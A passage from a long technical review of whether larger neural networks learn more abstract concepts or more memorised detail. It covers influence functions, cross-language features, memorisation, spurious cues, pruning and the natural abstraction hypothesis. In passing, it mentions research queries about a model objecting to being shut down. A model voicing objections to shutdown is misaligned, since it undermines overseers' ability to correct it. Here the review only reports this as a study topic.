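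Even the largest model failed to generalise when a name and its description appeared in reverse order, which people find easy. Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training sentences about a fictional country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a sentence hardly affected its influence as long as the name came after the description. When they put the name first, the influence dropped sharply, and removing the description as well made no further difference. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone, so the model had not transferred the relation between the name and the description.

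Translation showed the same weakness. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, passages with the Mandarin first had much less influence than the same passages with the English first, across model sizes. A larger model can thus connect texts in different languages and still depend on which comes first. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the lower layers represent text the model has already read, while the upper layers hold the details of what it is about to predict, so learning a fact in one order need not help with the other. They add that full training might overcome this in ways their method cannot detect.

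### Do influence scores find the right passages?

A highly ranked passage may share a query's theme but be influential for another reason. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by controlling what models could learn. They trained one GPT-2 model on all the data and another on the same data without any sentence that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. If only the first model learns to prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it presumably learned this from the sentences withheld from the second, so influence functions should rank those sentences highly.

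The highly ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property itself. The proportion that did, and how the others were relevant, varied with the property, the method and the scale of the model. This makes comparisons between model sizes less certain, because a change in how well the method works could look like a change in what the models have learned. Sindlinger and colleagues tested small models, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so it is unknown how serious this problem is at 52 billion parameters.

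Other studies give more reasons for caution. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used the same approximation as Grosse and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported the answer to a factual question were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found that ordinary keyword search was better than another influence method at finding passages that state a fact. Kowal and colleagues found that the usual influence scores favour passages that share a query's generic concepts over those with the specific trait of interest. Some of the thematic matches in the largest model may be of this kind. For example, a story about loneliness could match the general topic of a shutdown query without having taught the model to object to being shut down.

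Sindlinger and colleagues also summarise Grosse and colleagues' 2023 study as showing that surface features drive influence. The study's examples fit that description for the smallest model but not for the largest. Comparing them is therefore good evidence that the models differ, but weaker evidence of how abstractly the largest one generalises.

### Counting the features that languages share

A more direct approach is to look inside the model for features that respond to the same meaning in several languages. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses a large dictionary of features to imitate the calculations of several layers rather than to reconstruct one layer's activations.

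Lindsey and colleagues first asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts activated largely the same features for smallness, for opposites and for largeness, together with separate features for each language. Of the 27 features that the researchers had classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of them affected the answer enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

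To test whether the model used these features, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for opposites and added synonym features taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The change required about six times the features' normal strength, so it is stronger evidence of what the features can do than of how much they matter in ordinary use.

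They then measured sharing more widely, using paragraphs on many topics and Claude's translations of them. For each pair of languages and each layer, they counted the features active somewhere in both versions of a paragraph and divided by the number active in at least one. If an English paragraph activates 100 features and its French translation activates 80, with 60 in common, the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5. They compared the result with the overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, since some features are active on almost any text.

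Feature sharing between languages was highest in the middle layers and low near the input and output. Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large for Chinese paired with English or French, which use a different writing system from Chinese. Anthropic reported in its summary of the study that Haiku's proportion of shared features was more than twice the smaller model's.

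This is a clear example of superficially different cases having similar representations. But the comparison involves only two models, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes the other one as smaller and less capable. Comparing two models cannot separate the effect of size from those of capability, depth or training data. The dictionaries also need to be comparable. If one dictionary split a concept into an English feature and a French one, its model would appear to share less between the languages, even if both models represented the concept the same way.

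### Shared features in much smaller models

Small models can share features between languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Some had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, less than a quarter of the size of Grosse and colleagues' smallest model. Others had 4 layers and about 68 million parameters.

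Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. If p_l is the share of its activity in language l, the score is

H = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5.

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score rose towards the middle layers and fell near the output. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, an openly available model with about a billion parameters. It also held when English made up 90%, 20% or none of the training data. In the 4-layer model, all the layers had similar scores.

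Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern requires a minimum model size. But the models also differed in depth and training data, with the 12-layer models trained on web text and the 4-layer ones on simple children's stories. Depth may well explain the result. In the 12-layer models, the tokeniser often broke Arabic words into small fragments, and the first few layers mostly put them back together. If a 4-layer model needed as many layers for this, it would have almost none left for anything more abstract.

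These results limit what one can conclude from Haiku. If a model with 178 million parameters already has shared features in its middle layers, making it larger may increase sharing without introducing a new kind of representation. The scores also measure something slightly different from the overlap that Lindsey and colleagues measured. A feature for full stops could be active equally often in all five languages and get a high score despite having nothing to do with meaning. Comparing a text with its own translation is a stricter test, especially with unrelated texts as a baseline.

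### Carrying a grammar over to new words

In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can apply an abstract rule to new material, which neither influence scores nor feature counts show. They used two tasks with the same grammar but different words, and tested T5 and GPT-2, two families of language models already trained on ordinary text.

Task A was to translate sentences of unfamiliar words, such as "soke incurve", into formulas like INCURVE(SOKE). Task B was to do the same with familiar English words. For example, "Emma liked that a girl saw" becomes LIKE(EMMA) CCOMP SEE(GIRL), where CCOMP links the two clauses. The training sentences for task B had at most two levels of nesting, while the test sentences had up to 12. The models could not learn to handle such deep nesting from task B alone. They could learn it from task A, but only if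 they learned that task's grammar and not just which of its words go together.

An and colleagues also needed to rule out a general benefit from extra training, so they made task C, which had the same words as task A but reversed the order in the formulas. A model that practised task C got as much training, but on the wrong grammar.

T5-Base, with about 220 million parameters, got 23.1% of the nested sentences correct after training on task B alone. It got 88.2% correct when trained on task A first and 15.4% when trained on task C first. GPT2-Medium, with 345 million parameters, rose from about 2% to just under 50% when trained on task A first and stayed below 3% when trained on task C first. In both models, almost all of the improvement came from the shared grammar.

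The effect grew with size in both families, as the percentages of correct answers show:

| Model | Task B only | Task A, then task B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 9.0 | 34.4 | 25.4 |
| T5-Base | 23.1 | 88.2 | 65.1 |
| T5-Large | 19.5 | 94.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT2-Medium | 2.0 | 48.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT2-Large | 3.4 | 68.7 | 65.3 |

The 9.0 for T5-Small is doubtful, because An and colleagues list a maximum of 6.0 for the same runs, but a lower figure would only make the gain slightly larger. The difference between T5-Base and T5-Large is also uncertain, because individual runs ranged from 72.8% to 96.9% for T5-Base and from 83.2% to 97.2% for T5-Large. T5-Small is clearly behind both, with a best run of 47.4%.

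Training on more distinct examples of task A did not make up for T5-Small's smaller size. T5-Large reached 90.4% with only 1,700 different examples, while T5-Small reached 39.4% with 680,000. All the models trained on task A for the same number of steps, so the extra examples increased the variety of T5-Small's training data but not the amount of training.

This is some of the best evidence for the rival claim, because it tests whether a model can apply a general rule to new words, and the larger models did much better. However, An and colleagues ran the task C comparison only on T5-Base and GPT2-Medium. At the other sizes, part of the gain could come from something other than grammar, although this would be surprising given how little task C helped those two models.

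### Directions for truth

Truth is another abstract property that a model might represent in the same way across topics. Researchers can find the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false statements about one topic, such as which country a city is in. They can then check whether the same direction separates true from false statements about another topic, such as which of two numbers is larger. Yang and colleagues' abstraction score similarly compares the direction for shape in red objects with the direction for shape in blue ones.

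Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested models from the Llama family in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They concluded that large enough language models represent the truth of simple factual statements as a direction in their activations.

A smaller model might fail such a test because it does not know the facts. If it has never learned which country a city is in, its activations cannot separate true statements about the city's location from false ones, even if its concept of truth is general. A fair comparison between sizes would use only statements that every model judges correctly.

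### Size or skill?

Nearly all of this evidence confounds size with loss, because the larger models usually also have a lower loss. Perhaps any model develops more abstract features once it predicts text well enough, whether through size, better data or longer training. A small model that reached the same loss would then have equally abstract features.

Details of the experiments make this plausible. The answers about shutdown and other topics in Grosse and colleagues' study came from an assistant based on a larger model than any of the four they analysed. The smallest of the four might never have produced such answers. If it could not follow an answer's argument, learning some of the answer's words would be the easiest way to make that answer more likely.

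Two other results from An and colleagues show that equal accuracy on a task does not guarantee equal abstraction. They repeated the experiment with versions of T5-Base and GPT2-Medium that started from random weights instead of being pretrained on general text. These models still got more than 98% right on new examples of task A, but training on task A hardly helped them with task B. T5-Base rose only from 0.1% to 1.0% on the nested sentences. The model that reached 88.2% had the same architecture and size, so pretraining made the difference.

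An and colleagues also tested T5-Base on task B at regular intervals while it learned task A. Its accuracy on task A reached 90% of its final level about 48,000 steps before its transfer to task B did. If larger models move through these stages faster, the gains in the table could partly reflect how far each model had progressed in training, and smaller models might catch up with longer training.

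These findings are evidence against the idea that abstraction comes from skill at a single task. It could still come from general skill at language, which earlier training on ordinary text would have improved.

Separating the effect of size from that of general skill would require comparing models of different sizes at the same loss on ordinary text, which Grosse and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues, and An and colleagues did not do. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* offers indirect evidence, since its wide networks had similar internal representations when their loss curves coincided. That would fit the view that skill matters more than size, but the similarity was weaker in language modelling, the most relevant task here.

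A direct test would compare the small model with a copy of the large model saved when its loss equalled the small model's final loss. The Pythia models that Conklin studied would suit this, because their developers released copies from many stages of training. Researchers could measure the proportion of features that each model shares between translations, using several dictionary sizes. If the proportions were equal, general skill would explain the difference between the finished models. If the large model still shared more, size would have an effect of its own, and if it shared less, the result would support the original claim. The large model would have had less training when the losses matched, so it might not yet have moved from memorising to more general features. Repeating the comparison at several levels of loss would therefore help.

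The answer would matter more for theory than for practice, because someone choosing between two finished models would probably find more abstract features in the larger one whatever the cause. A real effect of size also would not refute the original claim about storage. Morris and colleagues estimate that language models in practical use are usually far too small to store all their training text, so perhaps none of the models in these comparisons had the spare capacity that the original claim is about.

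## What larger models add: memorised detail and surface shortcuts

Increasing a language model's size seems to make it more abstract, but it also makes the model recite more of its training text. Larger networks can also rely more on misleading cues, and larger language models are worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. These results are the best evidence that extra size reduces the pressure to generalise, but they support the original claim only if the added detail replaces general concepts.

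The English past tense shows how detail can either add to a rule or replace it. A young child who knows only the rule "add -ed" says "walked" but also "goed". An adult knows the rule and its exceptions, such as "went". A phrasebook might list hundreds of past tenses and contain no rule. The adult and the phrasebook both have more detail than the child, and only new cases show which of the two also has the rule. For example, of the two, only the adult can form the past tense of an invented verb such as "blick".

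### Reciting training text

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the GPT-Neo models recite their training text. These models have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and all were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. The researchers gave each model passages from the Pile with the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) removed, and had it continue each passage by choosing the most likely token at every step. They counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced the missing tokens exactly.

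"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested roughly 500,000 passages, deliberately including many that occur repeatedly in the Pile. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of memorised passages by 19 percentage points, or about 6 points per doubling. The effect was smaller in a random sample, where the largest model completed 7% of 1,000-token passages when given the first 950 tokens, and the smallest completed 4%.

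Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models are simply better at guessing text they have never seen. They gave the same passages to the GPT-2 models, which had learned from other web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models had no clear advantage over smaller ones. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Most of the increase in completions with GPT-Neo's size must therefore have come from having seen the text in training.

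Training data and method can affect memorisation more than size does. The 66-billion-parameter model in the OPT family, which was trained on a different mixture of text with duplicates removed, reproduced less of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model. T5 models, which learn by filling in missing words, also reproduced far less than GPT-Neo models of similar size. Within each family, however, larger models reproduced more.

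Larger models also memorise faster. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of text. They counted how many passes through the text each model needed to predict 90% of the next tokens correctly. Larger models needed fewer passes, even with the same step size, and later forgot less.

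This measure counts every correct prediction as memorised, including words that any reader of English could guess. But Tirumala and colleagues also found that larger models generally memorised more before their predictions of new text started to get worse. They were therefore storing more of the training text while still getting better at new text, as one would expect if detail adds to general knowledge.

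*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters under the same conditions. The smaller model recited less of its training text and also did worse on other tasks. It recited text exactly so rarely that the comparison had to use a score for overlapping wording instead.

### Telling recall from prediction

A model can complete a passage word for word without having seen that exact passage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 sequences that OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, could recite. It removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new version of the model. The new version could still complete a significant share of the sequences, perhaps because the data contained near-copies or the wording was predictable. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics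 of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), which studied the Pythia models, also questions whether exact reproduction of 32 tokens is a robust definition of memorisation.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a way to filter out common text. Let p be the beginning of a passage and s its continuation. They count the passage as memorised only if P(s|p) is high and the ratio

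P(s|p) / P(s)

is also large. P(s) is the average probability that the model gives to s after many unrelated beginnings from the training data. For example, a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that name is a common placeholder. The name is then fairly likely after other beginnings as well, so the ratio is small.

For the largest LLaMA and OPT models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier tests would label as memorised failed this test. Tiwari and colleagues also found that larger models recited more text, but a smaller share of it generally passed. The amount of memorised text can still grow. If a larger model recites 400 passages instead of 100, and the share that passes falls from 40% to 20%, the number of memorised passages doubles from 40 to 80.

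The test can also misclassify rule-following as memorisation. The continuation "10, 12, 14" is very likely after "2, 4, 6, 8" but unlikely after most other text, so a model that had learned to count in twos would seem to have memorised the sequence.

Random data avoid this problem because they contain no rule to learn. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random 100-bit strings, showing some far more often than others. As in Morris and colleagues' experiments, the amount a network could store grew in proportion to its parameter count. Larger networks also needed fewer presentations to memorise a given string.

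Part of the reason is that the networks got better at memorising with practice. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones partway through training, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. Rarer strings, which the networks memorised later in training, also took fewer presentations. In 12-layer networks, a string ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many presentations. This improvement extended to rarer strings in larger networks, and the largest one-layer network memorised some new strings after seeing them once.

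In the one-layer networks, the attention part, which gathers information from earlier in the string, learned to produce activations that identified whichever string the network was reading, even a new one. The feed-forward layers stored the strings themselves. Nguyen and colleagues took a network that had forgotten its original strings after training on new ones, and restored only its old feed-forward weights. The network could then recall the original strings better than chance, even though its attention weights still came from the later training. Memorising therefore relied partly on a skill that carried over to new strings.

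### Misleading cues

Some larger networks do worse on new examples, which is stronger evidence for the original claim than recitation is. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on data with a cue that usually matches the right answer, in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In the Waterbirds dataset, a network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue is the background, because most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. In the CelebA dataset, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is gender, because few of the blond people are men.

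Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of answer and cue. Sagawa and colleagues gave the groups equal total weight in training, so each waterbird on land counted for more than each waterbird on water. They measured the average error on new images and the error in the group with the highest error.

The CelebA experiment varied the width of an image network from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds experiment passed photographs through a fixed, pretrained network and varied the number of random features computed from its output, from 1 to 10,000. A third experiment used simulated data with a true feature and a cue, and also varied the number of random features. The table compares the error in the worst group for the best small models and for models large enough to fit every training example.

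| Data | Best small model | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% |

By contrast, the large models had a lower average error in all three cases. They also classified every training example correctly, including exceptions such as the blond men, but they misclassified most of the blond men in new photographs.

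Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the large models relied on the cue and memorised the exceptions. The small models lacked the capacity to memorise them, so they had to use the true feature. The simulation supports this explanation, because when the researchers replaced the cue with noise, a large model had the lowest error in the worst group.

This matches the original claim's prediction, except that the cues are not low-level details. The type of scenery in a photograph is a fairly general property, and a person's gender is arguably more abstract than their hair colour. The large models used a less reliable property and memorised the exceptions, which is different from moving to a lower level of abstraction.

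### Why training can favour the cue

A large model could also use the true feature and memorise the examples in which that feature is unclear. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever solution requires less memorising. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, the background is misleading in 50 of them and the bird is hard to make out in 100. A model that relies on the background has to memorise 50, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise 100. If the background were misleading in 200 photographs, relying on the bird would require less memorising.

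They proved a version of this for a simple linear model. Its input contains the true feature, the cue and a large number of noise values that differ from one example to the next. The noise values let the model memorise an example without affecting its other answers. Among all the weights that fit every training example, training approaches the solution with the smallest weights. Let n be the number of examples, m the number of exceptions to the cue and σ² a constant that sets the strength of the noise. Under certain conditions on the data, some solution that ignores the true feature has a sum of squared weights of at most

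γ₁² + γ₂m/σ²,

while every solution that ignores the cue has a sum of at least

γ₃n/σ²,

where γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are positive constants. If exceptions are rare enough, m is much smaller than n and the cue needs smaller weights. In Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, a preference for small weights leads a network from memorised answers to a rule. Here the same preference leads it to an unreliable cue.

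The proof also explains why giving the exceptions more weight stops working in large models. A small model that relies on the cue gets the exceptions wrong, so counting them more heavily raises its training error and pushes it towards the true feature. A large model has already fitted the exceptions, and in the linear model the extra weight then makes no difference to the final solution.

### When larger models handle the exceptions better

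Small models had the advantage only when the cue was at least as informative as the true feature. In the main simulation, the cue agreed with the answer in 90% of the 3,000 examples. When it agreed in only half of them, the large models did better on the worst group than any of the small ones.

Small models used the true feature only when training gave extra weight to the exceptions. Without that weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group. The weighting required someone to know the groups in advance and set the training procedure to treat them equally.

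Sagawa and colleagues reversed the effect of model size by discarding training examples from the larger groups until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger models then did better on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data with extra weight on the exceptions. Their average errors were nearly the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. The large network could learn to recognise hair colour in every group once relying on the cue no longer reduced how much it had to memorise.

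The Waterbirds experiment provides little evidence about the effect of pretrained model size, because the pretrained network stayed the same and only the classifier on top of it grew. A larger pretrained network might represent the birds more clearly, which would make the true feature less noisy. According to Sagawa and colleagues' explanation, this should weaken the background cue's advantage. The opposite could happen if the larger network also represented the backgrounds more clearly.

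### Predicting how people read

People usually spend longer on words they do not expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal,

−log₂ P(word | preceding words),

using the probability from a language model. One might expect better language models to predict reading times better, but Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse.

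Oh and Schuler tested how well surprisal from 17 language models predicts human reading times. The models came from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families and had between about 124 million and 66 billion parameters. One set of reading times came from 181 people who read stories one word at a time, and the other from tracking the eyes of 10 people who read newspaper editorials. The researchers first predicted the times from simple properties such as word length, then measured how much adding each model's surprisal improved the prediction. The smallest model in each family improved it most, and the fit got worse with each increase in size.

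The difference was especially large for nouns and adjectives, including names. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1, so its surprisal predicts that people will read the name faster than they tend to. For many of these kinds of word, the average surprisal differed by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models, so the largest typically gave the words over four times the probability that the smallest did.

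Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models may have memorised word sequences that few people would know, and that this may help the models most with rare nouns and adjectives. But Oh and Schuler sorted the words by grammatical category and sentence structure, not by frequency, so rarity is only a possible explanation.

In a later study, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) varied both model size and the amount of training text, and attributed most of the decline to the amount of text. Most models of commonly used sizes predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens and got worse with further training. Very small models also matched human expectations poorly, so some capacity was necessary. The models within each family in the earlier study were trained on the same text, so size must have played some part there, perhaps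 because larger models learn more from each passage.

A model can fit reading times poorly without having lost abstraction. If it has memorised more names than most people know, it will predict different words from the ones they expect, even if it handles grammar and meaning equally well. In the earlier experiments with fading memory, transformers that learned language better also became worse at predicting reading times.

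### What pruned networks forget

Researchers can also study what extra capacity does by removing some of it. Pruning sets a fraction of a network's weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned weights gradually during training and trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. The table gives their results for ImageNet, a dataset of images in 1,000 classes.

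| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. An image's answer counts as changed if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differs from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones.

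Pruning half of a network's weights hardly changed its average accuracy, but the drop in accuracy was concentrated in a small number of classes. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of images without telling them which ones pruning had affected. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects or to have a wrong or inadequate label. This fits the idea that a network with less capacity keeps what is common and loses detail.

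But pruning also made the networks worse at recognising unfamiliar images. With 90% of their weights removed, they were 40% less accurate than unpruned networks on images with one type of random noise. Cartoons, paintings and sculptures were also slightly more common among the affected images, at 5.8% compared with 3.4%. If pruning had left mainly general concepts, these networks should have been better at recognising an object across different styles and conditions. Hooker and colleagues think much of a network's extra capacity helps it generalise to unusual examples.

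The kind of capacity removed also mattered. The largest reduction in precision tested, storing each weight in 8 bits, significantly affected only 119 classes and left average accuracy at 76.46%. This agrees with Morris and colleagues' finding that networks make little use of extra precision in their weights. Pruned networks start out large, so they may keep solutions that a small network would never have found. The experiment therefore shows which abilities depend on the removed weights, but not what a network that was small from the start would learn.

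### Shortcuts from words to concepts

A wide network might connect surface details directly to high-level concepts, skipping the steps in between. In *Depth-Wise Attention (DWAtt)*, ElNokrashy, AlKhamissi and Diab (2022) propose this as a reason why the limited depth of large networks seldom causes obvious problems. Their example is a model that judges film reviews and treats the word "scary" as a sign of a negative opinion. This shortcut works for children's films but can fail for horror films, where "scary" may be praise.

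Their paper doesn't test this idea experimentally. They studied ways of combining information from different layers of a language model, mainly to help it learn to recognise names from a few examples. They compared a base and a large version of the model, but these differed in depth as well as width, and they measured accuracy, not reliance on shortcuts. The model in their "scary" example is also small and shallow. Conklin and Smith's results are some evidence against the conjecture, since their wider networks' representations of words depended more on context and less on the word alone.

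Researchers could test the conjecture by training networks of equal depth but different widths on reviews of many kinds of film. They would replace an early layer's activations for "scary" with those for a neutral word, while keeping the later layers' information about the type of film unchanged. If the conjecture is right, the word's direct effect on the network's verdict should grow with width and depend little on the type of film.

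### How to recognise replacement

A network can hold a rule and a list of arbitrary facts at the same time. Networks trained by So and colleagues, for example, learned to fill in new alignment tables and also memorised random bits attached to the training tables. A model can therefore recite more while having the same general concepts as before, or better ones.

To test whether memorised detail replaces general rules in larger networks or only adds to them, researchers could train networks of different sizes on the same data, containing both a general rule and exceptions to it. They would need to tune each size separately and train it long enough to learn the rule. If detail replaces the rule, larger networks would memorise more of the training examples but do worse on new examples that follow the rule. If detail is only added, accuracy on those new examples would stay level or rise with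 size.

The experimenters would also have to examine the networks' internal features, because a network may represent a general property without using it. They could freeze those features and retrain only the final layer on data in which the misleading cue is no longer useful. If this restored the large network's accuracy, that network still represented the general property. If it helped only the small network, the large one had probably lost the property or never learned it.

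None of the studies of recitation, reading times or pruning reports this pattern. Sagawa and colleagues come closest, since their larger models did worse on new examples that required the true feature. But they did not check whether those models still represented the feature, and the effect reversed when they balanced the data. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with modular addition, widening a network could also replace a partly learned rule with memorised answers, but the rule returned when they widened the network further.

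## Whether much larger systems would stop using human concepts

Some of the networks in these experiments could memorise their training examples, but no existing system can track every detail of the real world. Researchers disagree about whether a much larger system would still need concepts such as "tree" and "forest". Some think these concepts reflect how the world is organised, so any capable learner will find them. Others think the concepts suit the limits of human brains, and that a system with far more memory and computation could reason in terms of smaller parts instead.

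### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which has three parts:

- For most systems, a short summary contains almost everything that matters far away from the system.
- These summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use.
- Many different kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries.

His slides for Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* outline the reasoning. Let X be the complete state of some part of the world and f(X) a summary of it. The summary is a good abstraction if

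P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for any Y far away from X.

Someone who knows only the summary can then predict things far away in space or time as well as someone who knows every detail. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle, because noise wipes out the effects of individual atoms along the way. A few quantities are enough to describe a gas for the same reason.

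One numerical example in the slides measures how strongly distant variables vary together along each of several independent directions. The first three values are about 598,000, 121 and 0.19, so one direction accounts for nearly all of the relationship. This kind of calculation can show that a short summary exists, but not that people have a concept for it.

### A game that needs no categories

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners share concepts almost entirely because the learners are similar. It describes a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. The player moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. The score is the number of black pixels in the top half plus the number of white pixels in the bottom half.

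A program with 72 separate instructions, one for each combination of pixel and colour, could play perfectly without any notion of a top or bottom half. If training penalised long programs, it might produce a program with just four instructions, one for each combination of half and colour. The essay predicts that only the shorter program would use the two halves as categories. It also predicts that the categories would depend on the goal, so a player rewarded for a white border and a black centre would divide the grid into those two regions instead.

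The comparison between the two programs, which applies the original claim to storage, shows that a system with enough storage can do without a category, but not that it will. Song and Ye's larger networks could have stored all the answers to their division problems, but they usually learned the rule anyway.

Even the long program relies on an abstraction, because it responds only to the pixel under the cursor and ignores the other 35. Avoiding abstraction completely, even in this tiny world, would require a table with an entry for every combination of the 2³⁶ patterns and 36 cursor positions, about 2.5 trillion in total.

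The worry is more convincing for concepts that leave out useful detail. A gear's angle captures nearly everything about the gear that affects the rest of the machine, but total consumer spending captures much less of what affects an economy. Two economies with the same total can develop differently if different households do the spending. Economists use totals partly because nobody can track billions of people. A system that could might make better predictions and seldom need the total. As in rate–distortion theory, the best summary would depend on how many bits the system can use and what it is trying to predict.

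### From confused concepts to alien ones

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a conjecture by Olah, who studies the internal features of neural networks. According to the conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need. Concepts would then become clearer as models grow more powerful, up to about human-level performance. Beyond that, they would remain clear but become increasingly alien to people. Olah commented that the post described his views fairly accurately.

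At small sizes, the conjecture predicts muddled concepts, while the original claim predicts general ones. At large sizes, both predict a move away from human concepts, but an alien concept need not be low-level. A commenter asked Olah about AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Olah could only speculate, but thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped people could understand them with effort. A concept that summarised a whole board position in a way no player had noticed could be more abstract than the players' own.

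The evidence for the conjecture is limited. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier that is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. InceptionV1 is deeper and more accurate but has only about a twelfth as many weights. The example therefore links clearer concepts to better performance or greater depth, not to more weights.

In a review in the comments, Daniel Filan doubted that the classifiers' concepts were as human as they looked, because researchers did not know how the networks constructed them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most strongly activates a unit, they find bizarre pictures, which suggests that they misunderstand what the unit represents. The final stage, in which concepts become alien, was a prediction about models that did not yet exist. Hubinger thought those concepts might be hard to interpret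 only because of the limits of human examiners, and that people with AI assistance might still understand them.

### Low-level reasoning is correct but costly

In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, a defender of the hypothesis replied that a system can reason at a low level, but only very inefficiently. Simulating the world at the quantum level, for example, might take exponentially large amounts of computation. Abstractions that do not match the world may be efficient, but they lead to wrong predictions. The defender argued that reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be both efficient and correct, and therefore expects almost all highly capable systems to use them.

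The defender also said that it would count against the hypothesis if learners with general-purpose abilities failed to converge, even if their constraints or goals differed. A specialised or less capable system may use only some of the natural abstractions. The pixel game is therefore a weak counterexample, because playing it well requires no general ability.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, argues that every physical system has limited computation because computing uses up physical resources. The essay estimates that describing an apple at atomic precision takes about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, whereas a handful of variables such as position and momentum is often enough.

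However, a system with limited computation can still have far more of it than a person. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person can keep track of ten variables and a larger system can keep track of ten trillion. That is still only a trillionth of the number needed for the apple's atoms, so the system could not replace "apple" with a description of them. But it could store three numbers about each of the roughly three trillion trees on Earth, which would let it replace "forest" with a list of trees.

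The reply therefore rules out a system that describes the world completely at a low level, but not one that works somewhat below the level of human concepts. The looped network appears to have used the cell rule for rule 54, which suggests that a system can work at even the lowest level if its world is small enough.

A system large enough to model fine detail may still have reasons not to. Modelling every detail uses computation that could be spent on something else, and a coarser description is enough for many purposes. Detailed simulation also requires detailed measurements. In a gas, tiny errors in the measured positions of molecules grow quickly, so a larger computer would not make a molecular simulation much better at predicting the distant future.

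A system that deals with people would also benefit from keeping their concepts. One commenter imagined both players of the pixel game on the same board, where each would have to predict the other's moves and so would benefit from learning the other's categories. Similarly, a system that predicts what people say or do would benefit from learning what they mean by "forest", even if it used a list of trees to predict how a fire would spread. It could stop using a human concept for some purposes and still use it to predict people.

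### Concepts that depend on shared pressures

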